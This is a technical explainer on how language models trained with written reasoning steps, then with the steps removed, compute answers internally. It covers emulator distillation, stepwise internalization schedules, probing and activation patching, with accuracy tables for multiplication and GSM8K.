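# What language models compute in place of written reasoning steps after training removes them

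## Written reasoning, single passes and what it means to internalize steps

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. On tasks such as multiplication or word problems, these models answer more reliably if they first write out intermediate results. These written steps, called an explicit chain of thought, take time because the model produces them one piece after another. Since 2023, several research groups have trained models with written steps and then removed the steps so that the models answer directly, sometimes still correctly. A small network can learn to multiply two four-digit numbers this way without writing down any partial results, although the same network fails if it trains only on questions and answers. To find out what the network computes in place of the missing steps, researchers have to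 look inside it.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or, in most arithmetic experiments, single digits and symbols. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after a given layer is the hidden state there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the work of layer ℓ as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

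h′_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

The attention block, Attn, has several heads that move information between positions. For every position, each head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, then copies in a weighted mix of what those positions hold. Information therefore never moves from later positions to earlier ones. A head might put half its weight on a digit of the first number and half on a digit of the second, which brings the two digits together at one position.

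The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately, so it can't move information between positions. For example, it can compute the product of two digits once attention has brought both to the same position. After the last layer, a linear map converts the hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The model uses these scores, called logits, to choose its output token.

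A single pass is one run through the model's layers, and it produces one token. The model appends that token to its text and runs another pass to produce the next. In the equations above, each layer computes from the hidden states of the layer below, at the same position and earlier ones, so information within a pass only moves up through the layers. This limits what a pass can compute. A two-layer network applies attention and an MLP only twice before it outputs a token, however long the text is. Information from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only through the output token, which becomes input to the next pass.

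### The two jobs of written steps

When a model writes an intermediate result, it can feed what it computed in a full pass through its layers back into the first layer. A chain of steps therefore adds one pass of sequential computation for each token it contains. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, describes the written text as external memory. It cites work by Cabannes and colleagues, who found attention heads that retrieve the latest written result so that the model can compute the next one from it.

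Written steps give a model a scratchpad when it answers. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) describes a second use, in training. A model that trains on worked solutions is corrected on every intermediate token as well as on the answer, so it learns the parts of the calculation separately. Internalization keeps this supervision in training but has the model answer without the scratchpad.

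Their example is 12 × 34, with all digits reversed, units first, because that order is easier for models. Long multiplication splits the problem into 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add up to 408. The table below compares the three ways of training a model on it. The last two columns give Deng and colleagues' results on four-digit multiplication with GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters. Speed is the number of questions answered per second, relative to the directly trained model.

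| Set-up | Training text for 12 × 34 | Output at answer time | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 2 1 × 4 3 = 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 | steps, then answer | 100% | 0.17 |
| Direct training | 2 1 × 4 3 = 8 0 4 | answer only | 29% | 1.00 |
| Internalized steps | with steps at first, without them at the end | answer only | 100% | 1.02 |

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) introduced the comparison, sorting the set-ups by whether training uses the steps and whether the model writes them out when it answers. The steps for a four-digit product run to 46 tokens, which explains the gap in speed. The gap in accuracy is harder to explain. Training that deletes the steps a few tokens at a time, as in the 2024 experiments, ends with the same task as direct training, which is to answer straight from the question. The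 two models also have the same number of layers and make the same number of passes per answer. They differ in the weights they have when they start that task, and only the weights from gradual deletion lead to a model that multiplies correctly. The network therefore had the capacity for whatever replaces the written steps, but direct training did not find it.

### A definition, and what it leaves open

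In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) define internalization in terms of a slow procedure that gets its result by calling a network with fixed weights, perhaps many times. A second network internalizes the procedure if it gives the same output on every possible input, has the same architecture as the first network but different weights, and runs faster than the procedure. In the case of written steps, the slow procedure generates T tokens, each from a slightly longer text than the one before, and keeps only the last. The second network must produce that last token in one pass. Tsilivis and colleagues compare internalization to practice rewiring a single brain. The same-architecture requirement distinguishes it from distillation, in which a student network, possibly with a quite different architecture, learns to imitate a teacher.

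A network that internalized a faulty procedure would have to reproduce its faults, so the definition does not require correct answers. It also does not specify how the network works internally, so two networks could both meet it and compute their answers in entirely different ways.

Agreement on every input is also a strict requirement. In their own experiments with counters, Tsilivis and colleagues found that transformers trained to drop their written steps often failed on unfamiliar kinds of input, and so had not internalized the procedure in the strict sense. Most experimenters use "internalize" in a weaker sense, to mean that on test questions like those in training, the model gives the same answers without written steps as it earlier gave with them.

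Multiplication can take more passes than the example with one final token. The model needs three passes to write the three-digit answer to 12 × 34, and up to eight for the product of two four-digit numbers. When it computes a late digit, it can use the question, the digits it has already produced, and the lower-layer hidden states at all those positions, so earlier positions can store intermediate results. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) analyzed a two-layer model with internalized steps and concluded that it computes products of digit pairs at early positions and retrieves them later, when it needs them for an answer digit.

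The emitted digits record less of the intermediate work than written steps would. In the tens column of 12 × 34, 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the model emits a 0 but doesn't write down the 1 it has to carry. It must either hold the carry in a hidden state or recompute it in the next pass.

### Three hypotheses

The oldest idea is that the network performs the removed steps in order, each in a higher layer than the one before. Deng and colleagues described it this way in 2023, contrasting "horizontal" reasoning along the text with "vertical" reasoning through the layers, and noted that GPT-3 has as many as 96 layers. If this is right, the intermediate results should appear in the hidden states in the same order, from lower layers to higher ones, and a network with too few layers for the chain should fail.

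There is some support for this outside arithmetic. Pan and colleagues review studies of questions that join two facts, in which early layers identify the connecting person or place and later layers use it. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the clearest case for internalized steps. In it, a four-layer transformer learns to compute whether the number of ones among 16 chosen bits is odd or even. The written steps form a four-level tree, with results for pairs of bits, then for pairs of pairs, and so on. As training blanks out the steps level by level, successively deeper layers compute those levels instead. In the finished model, each layer attends to exactly the two results it must combine.

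A second hypothesis is that the network does many steps at once instead of in order. A person adding 16 numbers on paper makes 15 additions in a row, but a machine with enough room can add eight pairs at once, then four pairs of sums, and finish in four rounds. A transformer can do this kind of parallel work across its token positions and its width, meaning the size of its hidden states and MLP blocks. Tsilivis and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Liu and colleagues that tasks consisting of T updates to a state always have solutions with a number of layers proportional to log T. In Tsilivis and colleagues' own training runs, extra width helped internalization more than extra depth, and even one-layer networks sometimes succeeded. These results count against a strict reading of the vertical picture, though both hypotheses can be true of the same network. The parity model just described,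 for example, works through its levels in sequence but does everything within a level at once.

The remaining possibility is that the network has found a shortcut, a computation that gives right answers on the training distribution without carrying out the steps in order. Pan and colleagues cite an arithmetic study by Lin and colleagues in which models treated operations as if their order made no difference. This worked while the problems followed a fixed template, but accuracy collapsed when the experimenters shuffled the premises.

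The line between a shortcut and parallel computation is blurred, and Tsilivis and colleagues use "shortcut" for parallel solutions as well. Adding numbers in pairs also ignores the written order, but it works for any numbers, while a habit learned from templates works only where the template holds. Both can be accurate on familiar questions, so experimenters need to test unfamiliar questions or examine the model's internals to tell them apart.

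### Looking inside, and what it can prove

The simplest method is input perturbation, in which the experimenter changes one part of the question and records the effect on the output, without examining the network's internals. Bai and colleagues swapped single digits of the two factors and measured the change in the logits of each answer digit, with 1,000 samples for every combination of input digit and answer digit. In 12 × 34, for example, the 1 cannot affect the units digit of the product, but both digits of 12 can affect the hundreds digit. If a model's hundreds digit never responds to one of them, the model cannot be multiplying correctly. A response to the right input digits shows that their information reaches the output, but not how the network uses it.

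A linear probe is a linear function that predicts a quantity from a single hidden state. The experimenter fits it to hidden states from many questions, each paired with the true value of the quantity, such as the sum of a column plus its carry. If the probe also predicts well on new questions, the quantity can be read from the hidden state. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding that the network uses the quantity, since it may be left over from earlier computation and unused by later layers. They recommend comparing each probe with a control probe fitted to random labels, to see how much of its success is due to the fitting. Even a linear probe can do a little computation itself. If a hidden state stores the numbers 2 and 4 along separate directions, a probe can return their sum even if the network never added them.

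*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe that reads from a model's hidden states whether a statement is true, and found that the features best aligned with the probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour. Probes can also miss information that affects a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found that some middle-layer states influenced the count although probes could barely read it from them, while final-layer states at the same positions were easy to read and had no influence. A linear probe may also fail because the network stores the quantity in a nonlinear form, so its failure is weak evidence that the quantity is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case in which nonlinear probes recovered the grammatical structure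 of sentences better than comparable linear ones did, in several languages.

Experimenters have to intervene in a model's computation to show that it uses the information in a hidden state. Activation patching replaces a hidden state in a run on one input with the corresponding state from a run on another, then lets the rest of the computation proceed. The standard example in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the inputs "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and a successful patch pushes the answer from one city towards the other.

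Arithmetic allows sharper predictions. Suppose a hidden state holds the product of the two units digits, and the network relies on this state alone for that product. The product is 8 in 12 × 34 = 408 and 12 in 13 × 34 = 442. Copying the state from the run on 12 × 34 into the run on 13 × 34 should then change the units digit to 8 and remove the carry into the tens, which gives 438. Neither problem has that answer, so it would be hard to explain in any other way why the model printed it.

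Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of copying. Restoring a state in a spoiled run with one from a good run tests whether the state is sufficient, while spoiling the state in a good run tests whether it is necessary. If a network computes a product and both factors are wrong in the spoiled run, restoring one factor won't correct the product, even though that factor is necessary. If the network keeps the same product in two places, spoiling one copy may have no visible effect. Some networks also have backup components that take over when the usual ones fail. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, showed in GPT-2 that patching components one at a time can miss those whose effect depends on the state of others, or exaggerate their importance.

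Patching can also mislead because it copies everything a hidden state holds, or because it creates a mixture that no real input would produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, therefore sets a demanding standard for claims about mechanism: patching should restore the behaviour, removal should destroy it, a simplified version of the proposed mechanism should preserve it, and the effects should carry over to held-out examples. However, held-out examples usually resemble the training data, so a shortcut that fails only on unfamiliar inputs could pass all four tests.

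## Distilling a teacher's written steps into a student's hidden states

In 2023, Deng and colleagues introduced implicit chain of thought, a method for training a model to reason vertically, through its layers, instead of in written steps. They trained one network to reproduce, layer by layer, the hidden states that a teacher network passes through as it writes out its steps. Ordinary distillation trains on the teacher's outputs instead. They hoped that a student given these hidden states would not need the written steps.

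### Teacher, student and emulator

The method uses three networks, all versions of GPT-2 with the same number of layers. The teacher trains in the usual way to write its steps and then the answer. For 917 × 412, it multiplies 917 by one digit of 412 at a time and keeps a running sum: 1834, then 9170, which makes 11004 so far, then 366800. One last addition gives the answer, 377804. (The model writes all of these with their digits reversed.)

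In the first stage, a student learns to answer from the teacher's hidden states. For each training question, Deng and colleagues run the teacher over the question and its steps and select one hidden state per layer. A small trainable network adjusts these states. The student receives the question without the steps, and at the position just after the question, the adjusted states replace the student's hidden states at the corresponding layers. The student then trains to produce the answer, while the teacher's weights stay fixed. The student's attention heads can use the inserted information when it computes the answer digits.

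This arrangement saves no time by itself, because the teacher still has to write its steps before anyone can copy its states. The second stage therefore trains another network, the emulator, to predict the states from the question alone. If z_l is the teacher's state for layer l and ẑ_l is the emulator's prediction at its own layer l, training minimizes the sum of squared differences:

Σ_l ‖z_l − ẑ_l‖²

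A small recurrent network processes each prediction before the next layer uses it, so the emulator is not quite a standard transformer.

In the third stage, the emulator's predictions replace the teacher's states in the student, and the joined system trains on questions and final answers, without written steps. Nothing in this stage keeps the emulator's states close to the teacher's.

Word problems required an addition to the emulator because the same problem can have several correct solutions. If someone owns 30 history books and 25 literature books, the teacher might write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30. An emulator that minimizes squared error would predict the average of the two states, which matches neither solution. Deng and colleagues therefore had the emulator first predict which token the teacher wrote at that point, then a state to go with it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems,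 this raised GPT-2 Small's validation accuracy from 11.2% to 20.2%. Multiplication did not need this addition because each question has only one set of steps.

### One state from each layer

For a four-digit product, the steps come to 47 tokens, counting an end marker. A 12-layer teacher therefore produces a grid of 12 × 47 = 564 hidden states while it works, and the emulator can predict only 12 of them, one per layer. Deng and colleagues took them along the diagonal of the grid, from the lowest layer at the first token to the highest layer at the last. With L layers and T tokens of written steps, the state for layer l comes from token

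t_l = min(⌊1 + Δ(l − 1)⌋, T),

where Δ sets the spacing. For multiplication, the best choice was Δ = (T − 1)/(L − 1), which spreads the states evenly over the steps. Here Δ is about 4.2, so layer 1 supplies its state from token 1, layer 2 from token 5, layer 3 from token 9, and so on up to layer 12 at token 47.

The emulator's task was meant to get harder gradually. Its first layer has to match a state that the teacher reaches before it has written any steps. Each later layer has to match a state about four tokens further on in the teacher's text, and the last must match one that ideally contains enough information for the teacher to begin its answer. In this literal version of the vertical picture, a single pass up through the emulator covers states that the teacher takes 47 passes to produce.

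Other choices of states did worse than the diagonal. With GPT-2 Small on four-digit multiplication, validation accuracy was 100% with the diagonal of the grid, 84.4% with the top row, 57.6% with the bottom row and 29.9% with the first column. The first column holds the states at a separator token that comes before the steps, so those states depend only on the question. Using them gave about the same accuracy as direct training, which suggests that the benefit came from states the teacher formed after it began writing the steps.

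### The collapse at five digits

The table gives test accuracy for the two sizes of GPT-2 to which Deng and colleagues applied the method.

| Model | Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 12 layers | direct | 29% | 1% | 13% |
| GPT-2 Small, 12 layers | distilled states | 97% | 10% | 20% |
| GPT-2 Small, 12 layers | written steps | 100% | 100% | 41% |
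| GPT-2 Medium, 24 layers | direct | 76% | 2% | 17% |
| GPT-2 Medium, 24 layers | distilled states | 96% | 96% | 22% |
| GPT-2 Medium, 24 layers | written steps | 100% | 100% | 44% |

The distilled system works at about 0.7 times the speed of direct answering, because the emulator has to run before the student can answer. It is still several times faster than writing out the steps.

GPT-2 Small's accuracy falls from 97% on four-digit multiplication to 10% on five-digit multiplication. Deng and colleagues suggested that the method needs enough layers for the intermediate calculations, and the spacing of the states fits this explanation. The written steps for five-digit multiplication take 75 tokens, so a 12-layer emulator must advance almost seven tokens per layer, compared with about four in the four-digit task. A 24-layer emulator must advance only about three, and accuracy returns to 96%.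 Depth alone does not help, since GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, gets 1% of five-digit products right when trained to answer directly.

However, GPT-2 Medium also has wider hidden states than GPT-2 Small, which confounds the comparison, and width mattered more than depth in the counter experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues. Twelve layers are also enough for the task, since in 2024 Deng and colleagues brought the same GPT-2 Small to 95% on five-digit products by removing the written steps a few tokens at a time. The 10% is therefore a limit of this training method. A likely cause is that the diagonal fixes how much of the written calculation each layer must have finished, although a network free to multiply several pairs of digits at once would not need to follow that schedule. It is also possible that the emulator predicted the states well enough but the student failed to use them. The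 published accuracies are for the emulator and student together, so they are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Training on the answers of a slower procedure

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-70B-chat, a model with 70 billion parameters, answer questions using a slow procedure that writes intermediate text. They then discarded all of that text and trained the same model to give the final output directly. The title borrows psychologists' terms for slow deliberation (System 2) and fast intuition (System 1).

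The method assumes that the correct answers are unknown, so it uses two other filters to remove bad training examples. One runs the slow procedure several times on the same question and keeps the majority answer, or drops the question if there is no majority. The other changes the question in a way that should not affect the answer. For example, when the model judges which of two responses is better, this filter shows it the pair in both orders and keeps the example only if the same response wins both times.

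| Task | Slow procedure | Direct answer before training | Slow procedure's score | Direct answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | rephrase the question, then answer | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking a coin through described flips | rephrase the question, then answer | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia questions containing biased information | rewrite the question without the bias | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
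| Judging two responses (agreement with people) | score on separate criteria, then merge | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| GSM8K word problems | written steps | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The slow judging procedure used about 2,100 tokens per decision, and the distilled student used four. In three of the tasks the student also outperformed the procedure it was trained on, which is possible because the filtered answers are better than the procedure's average answer. Without the filter, accuracy on the last-letter task was 87.5% instead of 98%.

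It is less clear how much reasoning these students internalized. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers to the last-letter questions, filtered in the same way, accuracy rose from 30% to 69.5%, so more than half of the improvement did not require the slow procedure.

The method failed on GSM8K, scoring 7%, and Yu and colleagues concluded that word problems require a different kind of reasoning from the other tasks. Their training data may also explain the low score, since they had 7,461 questions and only 57% of the answers they trained on were correct. Training on answers alone can do much better. When Deng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a model a tenth of the size, directly on 378,000 questions and answers, it reached 38%, still well short of the 68% it scored with written steps.

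For multiplication, distilling a teacher's final answers adds nothing to direct training, because a teacher that multiplies perfectly with written steps produces the same answers that direct training already uses. The student needs something else from the teacher, and Deng and colleagues' method supplies the teacher's hidden states.

### Reasoning models as their own teachers

Many recent language models can either write a long chain of reasoning or answer straight away, so a single model can serve as both teacher and student. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train models for multiple-choice and true/false questions. After reasoning, the model assigns a probability to each option. Training then teaches it to assign the same probabilities at the first answer token without reasoning, so it answers in one pass. These targets carry more information than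 the bare answers Yu and colleagues used, because they include the probabilities of the other options.

A distilled model with 27 billion parameters scored 79.2% on about 11,000 questions. The original model scored 73.8% without written reasoning and 79.5% with it. This is a much better result than Yu and colleagues got on word problems, but these tasks were easier to answer directly. Written reasoning raised the original model's score by less than six points, so most of the questions it could answer did not require it.

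In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) trained a student that sees only the question to match a teacher that also sees some fraction of its own reasoning, and they varied that fraction. The student writes a response, and training moves its next-token probabilities at each point towards the teacher's. If the teacher sees all of the reasoning, the student has to learn to go straight to the solution. This worked for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 86% to 92%, close to the teacher's 94%. The student learned to do without the teacher's 2,000 or so tokens of reasoning, but it still wrote responses of roughly 290 tokens, about as long as before training, rather than answering in a single pass.

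The second task was to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points share a colour. The same training lowered the student's accuracy from 29% to 12%. Training the student simply on the teacher's correct solutions, much as Yu and colleagues did, gave 89%. But on two sets of harder graphs, which need six colours instead of three or four, that student scored 11% and 26%, while the teacher scored 45% and 62%. The student may have learned a shortcut that suits the training graphs, or the harder graphs may need more computation than its short outputs allow.

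Applied systems have also used distillation of final outputs. *OneSearch-V2* (2026) describes a search model that originally did better when given extra keywords produced by reasoning. After self-distillation, it did slightly better without them. Like the 2023 method, *CODI* (2025) matches hidden states. Its training pulls the student's states towards the teacher's at every layer, although the student also produces continuous thoughts before it answers.

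### What a matched state shows

If an emulator reproduces a teacher's hidden state from the question alone, anything that can be read from that state can also be read from the emulator. Like a linear probe's result, this shows what information is present but not how the model computed it. For example, an emulator could match the state in which the teacher holds the running sum 11004 for 917 × 412 either by multiplying 917 by 2 and by 10 and adding the results, or by adding the products of single digits column by column. Squared error also weights every part of the state equally, so an emulator might match most of the state closely and still get the one digit that determines the answer wrong.

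Final-output distillation does not even require the student's hidden states to match the teacher's. Saini and Pandey (2026) note in *ThinkSwitch*, a very small trial with 15 training questions per subject, that their student's better answers do not prove that it reasons internally as the teacher does.

The third stage of Deng and colleagues' method further weakens the link to the teacher. On GSM8K with GPT-2 Medium, training on final answers raised the joined system's accuracy from about 10% (the paper gives both 9.4% and 11.2%) to 21.9%. When they kept the emulator fixed and trained the student alone, accuracy reached only 13%. Most of the gain therefore depended on letting the emulator move away from the states it had learned to copy.

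The token predictions added for word problems partly show this change. Before the third stage, they resemble the teacher's equations. For a problem whose steps are 4 × 2 = 8, 8 × 4 = 32 and 40 − 32 = 8, the emulator's tokens give the first two correctly and garble the third. After that stage, the tokens are strings of unrelated word fragments, and the strings for all four published examples begin with the same fragments regardless of the arithmetic. Deng and colleagues took this as a sign that the system's internal reasoning might differ from a person's. That is possible, but the final training does not reward the tokens for keeping their meaning, and the vectors that accompany them could still carry the intermediate results in another form.

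For multiplication there are no such tokens to inspect, so the 97% accuracy on four-digit products does not show whether the finished system computes the running sums. Deng and colleagues could have tested this with activation patching of the emulator's states, but did not.

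## Removing the written steps a few tokens at a time

In 2024, Deng and colleagues replaced the teacher, emulator and student with a single network and a schedule for removing the written steps. Their method, stepwise internalization, starts with a model that can already write out its steps and then the answer. They keep training it on the same kind of examples, but remove the first token of the steps, then the first two, and so on until only the questions and answers remain.

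### The loss and the schedule

Let x be the question, z_1, …, z_m the tokens of the written steps and y the answer. Training begins by adjusting the network's weights θ to minimize

−log P_θ(y, z_{1:m} | x).

Since the model predicts one token at a time, this loss is a sum with one term for each token of the steps and the answer. Each term is large if the model gave the correct token a low probability, given the correct text before it. When the first s tokens of the steps are gone, the loss becomes

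−log P_θ(y, z_{s+1:m} | x).

Once s reaches m, the loss is just −log P_θ(y | x), the same as in direct training. After a token is deleted, the model is no longer trained to predict it and can no longer read it when predicting the remaining tokens. Training then favours computing the missing digit only if this helps the model predict those remaining tokens.

The number of deleted tokens grows at a steady rate:

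s(t) = ⌊Δ · t / T⌋

Here t counts training updates, T is the number of updates in one pass through the training data (an epoch), and Δ is the number of tokens to delete per epoch. Deng and colleagues used Δ = 8 for multiplication. With 808,000 training problems in batches of 32, an epoch has 25,250 updates, so training removes one token about every 3,150 updates. Removing all 46 tokens of written steps for a four-digit product takes just under six epochs, and removing all 246 for a nine-digit product takes about 31.

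The table shows 12 × 34 through the whole process, with digits reversed as before. The first equals sign marks the end of the question, and the second marks the start of the answer.

| Tokens deleted | Training text | What the last deleted token was |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 1 × 4 3 = 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 | – |
| 1 | 2 1 × 4 3 = 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 | units digit of 12 × 4 = 48 |
| 2 | 2 1 × 4 3 = + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 | tens digit of 48 |
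| 3 | 2 1 × 4 3 = 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 | plus sign |
| 4 | 2 1 × 4 3 = 6 3 = 8 0 4 | units digit of 12 × 30 = 360 |
| 5 | 2 1 × 4 3 = 3 = 8 0 4 | tens digit of 360 |
| 6 | 2 1 × 4 3 = = 8 0 4 | hundreds digit of 360 |

At first, the model can copy the answer's units digit, 8, from its steps. After one deletion, it has to get the 8 from the question. The answer's tens digit comes from 4 + 6 = 10. After two deletions, the 4 is missing but the model can still read the 6, and after five deletions, both are missing. The model therefore has to supply at most one more digit at each stage, and the remaining steps still help with everything else.

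### Keeping the training stable

Even so, a deletion changes the loss abruptly, and Deng and colleagues found that training often became unstable. They traced part of the problem to AdamW, the standard algorithm for updating the weights. For each weight, AdamW keeps running averages of the gradient (how fast the loss rises or falls as the weight increases) and of the gradient's square. Each update changes the weight by roughly the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. With the usual settings, the first average covers about the last ten updates and the second about the last thousand.

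Suppose the model has mastered one stage, so its gradients are near zero, and the next deletion makes them large. The optimizer's average of recent gradients catches up quickly, but its average of squared gradients does not. If the new gradient stays constant, each weight change grows to about six times the learning rate within ten updates. A fresh optimizer would keep each change equal to the learning rate, because it corrects for having seen few gradients. Deng and colleagues therefore clear both averages whenever the schedule deletes another token. Tsilivis and colleagues also reset the optimizer at each stage of their counter experiments. They shortened the average of squared gradients to about the last 20 updates, which by the same calculation would nearly remove the overshoot on its own.

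Resetting the optimizer doesn't prepare the model for the next deletion. A model can be perfect with s tokens missing and still have no practice with s + 1 missing. Deng and colleagues' remedy, which they call removal smoothing, is to delete a few extra tokens at random. They add an offset o to the scheduled number, with

P(o) ∝ e^{−λo}, o = 0, 1, 2, …

With λ = 4, the offset is zero for about 98% of examples, and the other 2% or so lose one or more extra tokens. The model trains on about 101,000 examples between scheduled deletions, so about 1,850 of them already have the format of a later stage.

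Each training update then works as follows:

1. Compute s(t). If it has gone up since the last update, clear the optimizer's running averages.
2. Draw o and delete the first s(t) + o tokens of the steps, or all of them if there are no more than that.
3. Update the weights using the loss on the remaining steps and the answer.

Deng and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for multiplication and trained on one GPU for at most 200 epochs or 24 hours. On GSM8K, where solutions vary in length, they left out sequences of more than 150 tokens. They deleted all remaining steps once the schedule called for removing 39 tokens, compared with a median solution length of 19 tokens in the training set.

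### What happens without each ingredient

Deng and colleagues tested these choices by changing one at a time and training GPT-2 Small on seven-digit multiplication, where the written steps take up 148 tokens.

| Variant | Validation accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Full method | falls to zero once, briefly, then recovers |
| No random extra deletions | falls to zero at about 50 deleted tokens and does not recover |
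| No optimizer reset | falls to zero at about 100 deleted tokens and does not recover |
| 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8 | training fails to converge |
| Deletion from the right instead of the left | much worse than the full method |

The runs without smoothing or without resets failed, even though smoothing deletes extra tokens in only 2% of cases. These failures are weak evidence that either ingredient is necessary, because the comparison shows one run per variant and the method is sensitive to chance. On nine-digit multiplication, Deng and colleagues published two runs of the full method that differ only in the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training, and one learned the task while the other failed.

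Tsilivis and colleagues' results show how large this variation can be. They trained networks with 30 random seeds per setting on counters, a task in which the model adds up a list of numbers and the total wraps round at n, like the hours on a clock. Nearly every run ended with either high accuracy or accuracy around the level of guessing. When runs split like this, the success rate is more informative than average accuracy, but Deng and colleagues did not report it for multiplication.

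### Why deletion from the left works better

Tsilivis and colleagues replicated the comparison of left and right deletion in a test on three counters. Deletion from the left succeeded in about a third of runs, and deletion from the right succeeded in none. Both orders end by giving the same network the same task, so the difference must come from the earlier stages of training.

Deng and colleagues suspected that the early tokens are easier to absorb because the model can compute them from the question alone and spread this work over all the question's positions. The last tokens depend on earlier steps. If training removes the last tokens first, the model has to either fit the missing work into the few positions between the last remaining step and the answer or, in principle, do it earlier, at the positions of the question, which would mean reorganizing a calculation it currently does step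 by step.

Tsilivis and colleagues explain the difference by position. In a counter, each written step adds one number to the running total. After several deletions, the model also has to add several numbers at once in a single jump. The same MLP block does both, and the model has to use the position to determine which to do. If steps are deleted from the left, the jump always happens right after the question, but if they are deleted from the right, it happens after the last remaining step. That position moves one earlier at each stage, so the model has to keep relearning where to jump.

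Both explanations fit both sets of experiments, since GPT-2 and the counter networks both mark each position with a fixed code. One test that could separate them would be to delete multiplication steps from the right but let the answer keep its original position numbers. If shifting positions cause the failure, this should help. Deng and colleagues kept the position numbers in their usual set-up and found that training was more stable but final accuracy was similar. This suggests that shifting positions disturb training, at least when deletion starts from the left.

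### Accuracy in 2024

In Deng and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 Small, stepwise internalization came close to the accuracy of written steps on multiplication, at the speed of direct answering. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

| | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits | 7 × 7 digits | 9 × 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of written steps | 46 | 74 | 148 | 246 |
| Direct training | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
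| Stepwise internalization | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Written steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Speed of written steps, relative to direct | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Memorization cannot explain these scores, because the training set covers only about 1% of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers and a negligible fraction of the nine-digit pairs. The score is slightly higher at nine digits than at five, probably because of variation between runs, since nothing makes the longer problem easier.

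Direct training does not always fail as badly as it did for Deng and colleagues' GPT-2 Small, which had neither easier problems to learn from nor a gradual removal of steps. They compare their results with MathGLM, a family of models trained without intermediate steps on a mixture of easier and harder arithmetic. The 100-million-parameter version reached 56% accuracy on five-digit products, and the 2-billion-parameter version reached 90%. They also cite Shen and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 Small on a mixture of short and long multiplications and got it to handle up to 14 digits. Including easier problems in training can therefore replace the gradual removal of steps, at least in arithmetic.

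Word problems were harder to internalize. The GSM8K results below cover four models.

| Model | Direct training | Stepwise internalization | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

Both GPT-2 models scored higher than they did with the emulator method. Mistral's 51% was also higher than the 44% that GPT-4, a much larger model, scored when prompted to answer directly. But Mistral recovered less than half of what it gained from written steps, and Phi-3 recovered almost none of it, which Deng and colleagues do not explain. The solutions have a median length of about 20 tokens, less than half the length of the steps for a four-digit product, so the number of tokens to remove does not reliably predict how hard a task is to internalize. Unlike multiplication, which uses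 the same sequence of operations every time, each word problem needs its own sequence.

GPT-2 Small also reached a limit on 11-digit multiplication, where it could internalize only some of the written steps. A version saved partway through the schedule answered more than 70% correctly at four times the speed of full written steps, but accuracy fell to zero once all the steps were removed. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. Runs often fail by chance, so the training procedure could also be the cause. Deng's later model, *gpt2-implicit-cot-multiplication-18-digits*, suggests that it is. Its files take up 501 megabytes, roughly what GPT-2 Small needs at four bytes per parameter. If it can multiply 18-digit numbers without written steps, as its name implies, a network of this size has enough capacity for far more than 11 digits.

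Training time grows with the length of the steps. The token counts that Deng and colleagues report fit 3N² + N − 6 exactly, where N is the number of digits, so the length grows quadratically, although they describe the growth as exponential. If training removes 8 tokens per epoch, deleting the steps for 11-digit problems would take about 46 epochs.

### Later versions of the schedule

Several groups have since changed the pace of deletion. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes experiments on algorithmic tasks in which 16 tokens are deleted at a time until 128 remain, then 8 at a time until 8 remain, with 16 epochs of training at every stage. These deletions are more abrupt than Deng and colleagues', but the model trains for at least one epoch per deleted token instead of an eighth of an epoch. Tsilivis and colleagues got counters to work without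 a schedule by mixing steps of all lengths from the start.

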